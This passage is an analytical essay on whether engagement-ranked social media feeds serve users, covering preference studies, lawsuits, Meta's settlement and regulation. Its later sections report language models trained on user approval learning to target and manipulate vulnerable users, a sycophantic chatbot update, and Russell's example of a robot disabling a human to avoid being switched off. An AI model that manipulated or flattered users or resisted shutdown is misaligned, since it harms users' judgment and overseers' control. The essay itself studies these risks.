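Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested that assumption in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American Android users. Some received a tool for limiting their future screen time, and it cut their use of the studied apps by about 16%. People with perfect self-control would not need such a limit. Others received money for using the apps less and kept using them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. People were also partly unaware of their self-control problems, so some of them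 probably open apps at times when they would have chosen in advance not to. Allcott and his colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model, and it implies that the remaining 69% has other causes.

### Asking people about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured how far engagement departs from what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

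The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
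| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

People preferred the ranked tweets overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a tweet from the middle of the ratings to about the 52nd percentile. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the unranked ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so their revealed preference was for a feed they barely preferred when asked.

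Milli and colleagues compared the feed with the newest tweets from the accounts people followed, so a platform can't explain the feed's angrier tweets by saying that people follow angry accounts. They also asked people about each tweet and found that people did not like the angriest political tweets from those accounts.

Participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats, and they rated about twenty tweets in a row, which may have tired them. The ranking may also have influenced whom they followed, so the newest tweets may not have reflected only their own choices. These limitations seem unlikely to reverse the result for political tweets. But participants were asked about single tweets ("Do you want to see tweets like this?"), and they might answer differently about a whole feed.

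### Arguing with what you dislike

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the values of 715 American X users with those expressed in their feeds. Each completed a survey based on a list of 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism, that psychologists have used for decades. The researchers scored the posts in each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds for the values they expressed.

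Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's ranking was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. In an account republished by Stuff, the researchers say the feed most favoured posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe.

Their explanation is that people engage with what they object to. When a user writes an angry reply to a post that offends them, the system learns to show them more posts like it. Epstein told 404 Media that replies are only a fraction of engagement but that the algorithm seems to learn more from them, especially among Democrats. X's published weights make this plausible, since a reply counts for far more than a like.

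*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (June 2026), an audit of X, found a similar imbalance. Compared with the "Following" feed, the "For You" feed showed left-leaning users 80.3% more toxic content, with no significant difference for right-leaning users. It also showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content, and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. Angry replies from the left could produce this pattern, but so could a ranking that favours right-wing posts for some other reason.

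A clash of values also does not prove that a user would rather not see a post. Someone who cares about the environment may want to know what an oil company's spokesman has said, and may reply because they think it is important to correct him. Asking users about each tweet, as Milli did, tests what they want more directly. Both studies also concern a site that makes arguing easy and gives replies a high weight, so they are weak evidence about feeds of mostly cookery videos.

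In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, some of the young adults suspected that highly opinionated people interact with posts more often and more intensely, and so have too much influence on what everyone sees. The study didn't measure this, but it fits the way platforms make predictions, since the feed of someone who rarely clicks depends heavily on what similar, more active users click.

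### Teaching the feed by holding back

Clegg's essay has a section called "How to train your Facebook algorithm". Ali Shirali's model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* shows how much patience this training can take when people can do it only through their own behaviour.

In one of Shirali's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works. She is a fan of a singer whose songs distract her, and she listens for longer once one of them starts. A system that maximises listening time will play the singer. To change its behaviour, she has to refuse songs she would quite enjoy.

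Suppose that a calm track is worth 1.0 to her, a song by the singer 0.8 and silence nothing. Refusing the singer costs her 0.8 now. If the system then switches to calm music, she gains 0.2 at each later step. This is worth doing only if she looks far enough ahead:

minimum horizon = value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

Here she has to look at least five steps ahead (1.0 / 0.2) to turn down the singer. If the singer's songs were worth 0.95, she would have to look 20 steps ahead, although she would lose less from each distraction. If she doesn't look that far ahead, she will accept the singer every time, and the system will have no reason to offer anything else.

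The threshold applies when other people's tastes determine what the system plays by default. The system is easier to redirect if enough listeners want calm music. The singer's devoted fans make it harder to redirect, because the system cannot immediately distinguish the woman at her desk from someone who wants to hear the singer all afternoon.

A button for showing disinterest helps even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If pressing it lowers the woman's utility by 0.1, and people listen to the singer for twice as long as to calm tracks, the minimum horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button lets her tell the system what she wants without giving up all the songs she enjoys in the meantime.

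Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, though real users know less than this, and that the system has learned how they behave. The button helps in the model only because the system acts on it.

### Whether the buttons work

In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation used data from nearly 23,000 volunteers to check whether YouTube kept recommending videos similar to ones people had rejected. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

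In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts each watch many videos on one topic and then try to get rid of that topic. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of such videos from the homepage on average, but it had little effect on the recommendations next to a video.

The two results can both be right. The automated accounts pressed the same button repeatedly, which few people have the patience to do. The button therefore seems to work for a persistent user who wants a topic off the homepage, but much less well for someone who presses it occasionally. Many people never press it. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know the button existed.

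Other controls have been hard to find. Platformer noted that Facebook had hidden its option to sort the feed by date in obscure menus until 2021, when it moved the option to the top of the feed to coincide with Clegg's essay. Clegg concedes in the essay that the option "hasn't always been easy to find".

Carmi (2021), in *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's myth of the empowered user*, says that such controls put the burden on people who cannot realistically carry it. Carmi and her colleagues ran a national survey and dozens of focus groups with adults in the UK. People lacked the confidence to change their privacy settings and saw little point in trying, because they expected the platforms to change the settings anyway. These findings concern privacy settings and may not apply equally to a button under a video, but people who believe that no setting will last have little reason to look for one.

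An unused control is weak evidence of what people want, and a company cannot take it as approval. Clegg could answer that people leave their settings alone because they are happy with them, but Meta's own figures on hiding like counts suggest otherwise, because the default made so much difference.

Better controls might change this. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* reports experiments in which people used such controls to build feeds that matched their values, but it is unclear whether they would bother outside an experiment.

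### Leaving when everyone else stays

If people could easily leave a feed, their staying would be good evidence that it serves them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) examined this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with over 1,000 American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it, and $47 to give up Instagram. An economist would normally conclude that both apps are worth a good deal to the students.

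The researchers then asked students what it would be worth to them to have other students leave as well. On average, they were willing to pay $28 for this with TikTok and $10 with Instagram. Many stayed on an app they wished nobody around them had, because being the only one to leave would have been worse.

These results concern students, who may care more than most people about what their friends are doing, and many of whom like the apps, which the averages don't show. The results also have nothing to do with ranking, since a student could feel trapped on a purely chronological feed if everyone else was on it. But they weaken Clegg's argument that Facebook's interest in keeping people for decades protects its users. That argument holds only if unhappy users leave, and some will stay because their friends do.

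In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the pressure to stay lowers W, the value of time spent elsewhere. An evening away from the app is worth less when everyone is talking about what they saw on it. If W drops from 1 to 0.9 in the original example, the platform can make its content more moreish and lengthen visits from 15 items to nearly 17 before the user quits. The user appears more loyal only because the alternative has become worse.

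Kleinberg and colleagues note that when experimenters have persuaded people to stay off social media, those people have been no less happy on average, and some have been happier. In these experiments, generally only a small number of people left while everyone else stayed. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right, the benefits could be larger when whole groups of friends leave together.

### The case for trusting clicks

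Clegg writes that people "can generally be trusted to know what is best for them". Anyone who wants to replace engagement with something better has to explain who decides what counts as better, and why users should accept that decision.

Stated preferences can describe the person someone would like to be. Many people who say on a Sunday morning that they want history documentaries will watch a comedy on a Tuesday night after ten hours at work, and the comedy may well be the better choice. Kleinberg and his colleagues treat the planning self's view as what the person really wants. They say openly that they chose this perspective, and the mathematics doesn't require it. The planning self can also be wrong, for example by underestimating how much the person needs a rest.

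People's answers can also conflict. About half of the people in Carmi's survey liked platforms to personalise their experience, but more than 90% did not want companies to track their behaviour over time, which personalisation depends on. Carmi concludes, probably rightly, that people do not understand this. Even so, a platform trying to follow their stated preferences would have to choose between the two answers.

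The evidence that should most trouble critics of engagement comes from the study by Milli and colleagues. They built each person a feed of the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of about twenty the person had rated. This feed was happier and less angry than the engagement feed, with fewer partisan tweets and less hostility. But almost all of the drop in partisan tweets came from removing those by the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed that gave people the political tweets they asked for could be more comfortable to read without making them more tolerant.

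This may be partly because there were few tweets to choose from. The engagement-based algorithm had selected about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in the ratings by choosing the least hostile tweets instead of picking at random. That greatly reduced the hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers who ran the 2026 study of values have the same worry about their browser extension, which reorders feeds by people's own values. Epstein warned in the article by Stanford HAI that this could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes.

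What people say they want also depends on how general the question is. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* wanted news from both left- and right-leaning sources when asked what an ideal news feed should contain. Milli's participants, who were asked about one tweet at a time, rejected tweets from the other political side. Both are stated preferences, but the general answer is probably closer to a considered preference, because people gave it some thought and had no irritating tweet in front of them. However, people also give that kind of answer to sound fair-minded.

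The charge of paternalism is fair against some alternatives to optimising for engagement. If a platform thinks a post is bad for a user and hides it even though she asked to see it, the platform is overriding her judgment. The charge doesn't apply to a platform that asks her whether she wants more posts like this and acts on her answer, or to a screen-time limit that she sets for herself, as people did in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. In these cases the platform is following one of her own judgments over another.

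A platform that ranks by engagement also has to choose between a person's judgments. If someone says they don't want a certain kind of political tweet, and the feed keeps showing it because they can't resist replying, the platform has put their replies ahead of what they said they wanted. Clegg can't object to others deciding what is good for people while treating the resulting feed as users' free choice. If the feed has also helped form the tastes it serves, the argument that it gives people what they want is even weaker.

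The argument for using clicks is much stronger when little is at stake. People slightly preferred Twitter's ranked tweets overall, even though they liked the political ones less, so engagement was presumably a reasonable guide to the rest. Records of what viewers have clicked on and finished are probably as useful as any survey for choosing between two videos about mending a bicycle. They are a worse guide to how many videos people want to watch in an evening, or whether people want to spend the evening arguing with strangers.

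## Whether the fault lies in the algorithm, the company or the rules

LeCun's broadest objection to Russell was that feeds are the wrong kind of example. The problems Russell described "have nothing to do with AI per se", he wrote in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He saw them as problems of setting objectives for entities such as corporations so that they serve the common good, which is a matter of law, economics, policy and ethics. Societies have done this for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws give adults a reason not to steal. Laws also restrain companies and governments, which LeCun called super-human entities. He admitted that laws sometimes fail to control these entities, and thought those failures were a more immediate threat to humanity than AI. He expected machines to be easier to control than people, because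 engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly.

Russell replied that economists make the same point when they talk about externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. He described externalities as things the stated objective leaves out and the system damages while pursuing it. Pollution is fairly easy to measure, so a government can tax it unless the polluter is too powerful. He thought the cost of manipulating people's preferences and beliefs was much harder to assess, and therefore to tax or fine.

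Suppose a feed earns 1.0 cent by showing a post that insults political opponents and 0.8 cents by showing a civil one. Charging the company more than 0.2 cents each time it showed the insulting post would make the civil post more profitable. But to set the right charge, a regulator would have to know how much harm an insult does. Somebody would also have to decide which posts count as insults, whereas an inspector can measure a factory's emissions with a meter.

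Russell's comparison with economics is slightly loose. When a feed changes a user's tastes, she is a party to the transaction, so economists would not usually call the harm to her an externality. They use the word "internality" for harm that people do to their future selves without taking it into account. If she also becomes more hostile to her neighbours, the harm to them is an externality. She can at least try to protect herself by using the app less, but her neighbours have no say in how much she uses it.

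### Three gaps

A feed's objective can depart from the public good in three places:

- between the measure the algorithm maximises and what the company wants;
- between what the company wants and what is good for its users;
- between what is good for its users and what is good for everyone else.

Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by clicks, which worked against the company's own interests. Clickbait spread across the site, and more viewers kept coming back once YouTube changed the measure. The company therefore had good reason to fix the fault.

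Allcott and colleagues tried to measure how much time people spend on apps against their own better judgment. That time earns advertising revenue whether or not people would have chosen it in advance, so a company's aims can conflict with its users' good. Optimising a more accurate measure of what the company wants would not help these users, and might keep them on the app for longer.

Even a feed that satisfies its users can be bad for other people, such as those attacked in it, who didn't choose it. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from tweets people said they wanted still contained about as many attacks on the other political side.

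Russell's example conflates these gaps. Facebook's decision to drop clicks, which he took as proof of a wrong objective, may show only that clicks were a poor measure of what the company wanted. The harms he lists are different, since manipulation hurts users and a resurgence of fascism hurts everyone. A feed that made people more extreme and earned more from them would serve the company's interests well. So if the preference-change claim is true, the example mainly shows a gap between the company's interests and those of its users, with further harm to the public.

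Newspapers were inflaming readers for profit long before machine learning, which supports LeCun, but "nothing to do with AI" goes too far. An editor who sets out to inflame people knows what he is doing, and a court can question him about it. A ranking system can arrive at the same policy through training without anyone at the company choosing or noticing it, and it can treat every reader differently. This makes it harder to establish what the company knew and decided, which courts often ask.

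Russell himself extended the argument to companies. He described the corporation as a machine for maximising a fixed objective, and said that fossil-fuel companies had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and outwitted everybody else. He meant this as a warning about powerful optimisers of any kind. The example also supports much of LeCun's point, because the misaligned system in it contains no AI.

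### The Los Angeles verdict

American lawsuits have focused on how companies treat their youngest users. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design and operation of their platforms, in the first such case to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, said that compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. She also alleged that the companies had failed to warn users of the risks, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. TikTok and Snapchat's parent company, Snap, settled with her before the trial.

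Kaley started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Meta answered that her troubles had other sources, including a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said that it was more like television than social media, and that she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of one minute a day.

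Her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, not that the apps caused her illness. After nine days, a majority of the jurors decided that the lawyers had proved this. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

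The jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos that Kaley saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. That makes the verdict weak evidence about Russell's argument, because a ranking algorithm affects people by choosing content. Autoplay and endless scrolling, by contrast, can hold people even on a chronological feed. The jurors blamed the companies' design decisions and had no reason to consider whether an algorithm had learned to change anybody.

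The verdict does show that a court can award damages for harm that nobody can measure precisely. The companies face thousands of lawsuits, and three thousand awards of $6 million would come to $18 billion. Bengio proposed something similar in the 2019 debate, when he called for fining companies that hurt the common good even if they break no explicit law. But a negligence case needs an injured plaintiff, so people cannot easily sue a platform for making their country's politics worse.

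By early November 2026, the Los Angeles cases had not produced a second verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. Snap then settled with two more teenagers on 2 November, after jury selection had begun. These settlements do not establish whether the apps caused the injuries.

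A separate New Mexico jury found in March that Meta had violated state child exploitation laws and ordered it to pay $375 million. By October, the combined penalty for harms to children in the state had reached $942 million (The Straits Times, *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms*, 2026).

### A settlement that depends on rivals

The largest case so far ended without a verdict too. In 2023 a group of states sued Meta, alleging that it had built features that drive compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, though some news reports put the figure at $18 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18,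 which include:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- default blocks on notifications at night and during school hours;
- a ban on showing them the number of likes;
- the option of a feed that is not personalised.

The agreement, which a federal judge entered the same day, gave Meta six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

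The defaults will probably matter far more than the optional feed, since people rarely opt in, according to Meta's own figures on hidden like counts. The listed terms also do not change the ranking objective for teenagers who keep the personalised feed. Under the time limit, Meta no longer gains from keeping someone for a third hour, but it can still make its ranking as engaging as possible for the first two.

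Some of the terms depend on what other companies do. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta will also withhold about $5.3 billion unless Google and TikTok make similar changes and each pay a similar amount, according to legal commentator Clay Calvert's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). The argument for common rules, quoted by Scientific American, is that teenagers restricted on one app move to another.

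In an invented example, two apps each earn 10 from teenagers when neither limits their use. An app that adopts limits alone earns 6, while its rival earns 12. If both adopt limits, each earns 8. Whatever the rival does, an app earns more without limits. Managers might be willing to give up 2 to protect teenagers but not 4, so both apps could stay without limits even if everyone running them would prefer that both adopt them. In a case like this, the fault lies partly in the rules the companies compete under.

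Common terms can also serve the company that writes them. Calvert reports the criticism that the settlement amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta has used a lawsuit to shape the rules for its rivals. Other critics say that Meta is paying too little for a company of its size, or that stricter age checks will threaten privacy. The privacy group EPIC wants action on the data practices behind the harms. Its *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) also notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

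### Rules for the ranking itself

The European Union regulates recommender systems more directly. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections, public debate and children. The law therefore covers harms to the public that a negligence suit cannot easily address. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

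TikTok has been a main target of the act. In 2024 the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, opened proceedings over a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw the scheme from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It said TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the finding, which carries no penalty at this stage and which the company can contest before the Commission decides.

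New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The technology trade group NetChoice challenged California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Meta's settlement contains a very similar rule. The ruling therefore lends support to another criticism that Calvert reports, that some of the changes Meta agreed to would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if a statute required them.

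The free-speech objection rests on the idea that ranking is a form of editing. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that regulating ranking algorithms means regulating speech. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws on how platforms moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to decide which posts appear and in what order. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling on either law.

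A footnote in Kagan's opinion also leaves open whether a feed counts as the company's own expression if it responds only to what users do online, without regard to any independent standards for content. The more a company insists that its feed merely gives people what they want, as Clegg does, the harder it is to defend the feed as the company's expression. However, most large feeds also use quality scores and other rules, so few clearly fall within the footnote.

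The R Street Institute also warns that broad rules would make useful services worse. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a 2021 US Senate bill, would have required even small platforms to offer a feed that ignored most data about the user. The institute's paper gives the example of a hiking app that could no longer recommend nearby trails. The institute also criticises a California bill that would have made platforms liable when their algorithms delivered posts that violated civil rights law. Critics said platforms would have removed many lawful posts to protect themselves, and the governor vetoed the bill. The institute prefers to let users add their own filtering software, as Bluesky does, and trusts markets to correct most faults.

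The objection is strongest against rules that depend on what posts say. A charge on insulting posts would require officials to decide which political remarks deserve a penalty, whereas a rule against sending notifications to children at 3 a.m. would not. Markets work well when a bad measure costs the company money, as clicks did at YouTube, but they give a company much less reason to act when the loss falls on people who keep using the app or never used it.

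### Chatbots trained on approval

Some of the researchers who simulated feeds have since studied chatbots, which companies often train partly on users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one test, where only 2% of these users would reward manipulative answers, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. In some conversations, the models encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs. Extra safety training sometimes helped but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

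This experiment is closer to Russell's fear than most evidence about feeds, because training produced a harmful strategy that nobody had asked for. But the models exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had and did not need to give them new preferences, so the experiment supports the proxy claim more than the preference-change claim.

A milder failure reached real people in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly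 off, but small trials suggested that users liked it. YouTube and Facebook had also learned that short tests can favour a change that people later dislike.

Later research suggests that the problem goes beyond one update. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people talked to a chatbot about personal conflicts. Those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users approved more often of conversations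 with greater potential for distortion.

In both studies, users' approval is a poor guide to what is good for them. A system trained to maximise approval would have some incentive to distort users' judgment, even if its training ignored their later behaviour. Neither study shows that a deployed chatbot learned to distort users' judgment because doing so led them to give better ratings later.

### What carries over to more capable systems

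Russell wants the click-through example to support a conclusion about machines that resist control. In the 2019 debate, he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it a desire to survive. Zador objected that a real robot would risk retaliation, which Russell's toy problem leaves out.

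A feed can choose posts, videos or the weights in a formula, but none of these choices stops an engineer from retraining it or turning it off. The history of feeds is therefore very weak evidence that a more capable system would resist. It does show that competent companies can deploy a system to billions of people before they understand its effects.

Russell's better point is that profit can keep a harmful system running even when the system does nothing to prevent its removal. OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing an update that embarrassed it. By contrast, the states sued Meta in 2023 and got an agreement in 2026, and Meta can still decide how to rank the posts that teenagers see within their two hours. A more capable system would presumably be worth more to its owner, who would have a stronger reason to defend it. LeCun could accept this conclusion because it concerns companies'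 incentives and doesn't assume that the machine wants anything.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, gave a simple mathematical version of his remedy, a machine that starts out uncertain about people's preferences, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a feed is considering whether to start showing a woman a long series of political videos. It estimates a 0.8 probability that the series would be worth 10 to her and a 0.2 probability that it would be worth −30. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

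0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

If it asks first, and she refuses whenever the series would be bad for her, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The feed therefore does better by prompting her for an answer. If the system were certain that the series was worth 10, it would gain nothing by prompting her or by letting her stop it. The benefit also depends on her knowing what is good for her, and would be smaller if she often said yes to things she later regretted.

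The calculation changes if the feed can alter what she wants. Suppose it could first show her a few videos that would guarantee she values the series at 10. If the system scores plans by the preferences she will have afterwards, this plan is worth 10, which beats asking. The system's uncertainty about her preferences doesn't protect her, because it can remove that uncertainty by changing them. If it scores plans by her present preferences instead, the plan is worth only 2 and the system asks her. But then, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, it would keep acting on her present tastes even if she later outgrew them.

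Russell also suggested in 2019 that systems should be "minimally invasive", which means leaving alone any part of the world whose value is unclear. A household robot can follow this advice by not moving a vase, but a feed has to show something, and any selection of posts may influence the reader. A platform could still use the advice to choose between feeds, by avoiding those it expects to have large, lasting effects on people's beliefs.

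LeCun preferred objectives with a trainable part, so that people could teach a machine how to behave. He also suggested that if machines became too clever for people to set their objectives, equally powerful machines could do it. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio, whose group invented that method, pointed out that such judges tend to be biased. If the discriminator never changes, the generator ends up producing a single kind of output. A feed trained against a fixed model of what people want could exploit that model's errors in the same way, so people would need to keep correcting the model. Bengio still liked Russell's emphasis on uncertainty, because a system that accounts for its own uncertainty has a reason to avoid actions that might do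 harm.

Neither proposal settles whose preferences the machine should learn. A company could build a feed that was properly uncertain about what the company's managers wanted, asked them often and accepted every correction. The feed's objective would then closely match the company's aims, but users would be no better off unless the company had a reason to care about them.
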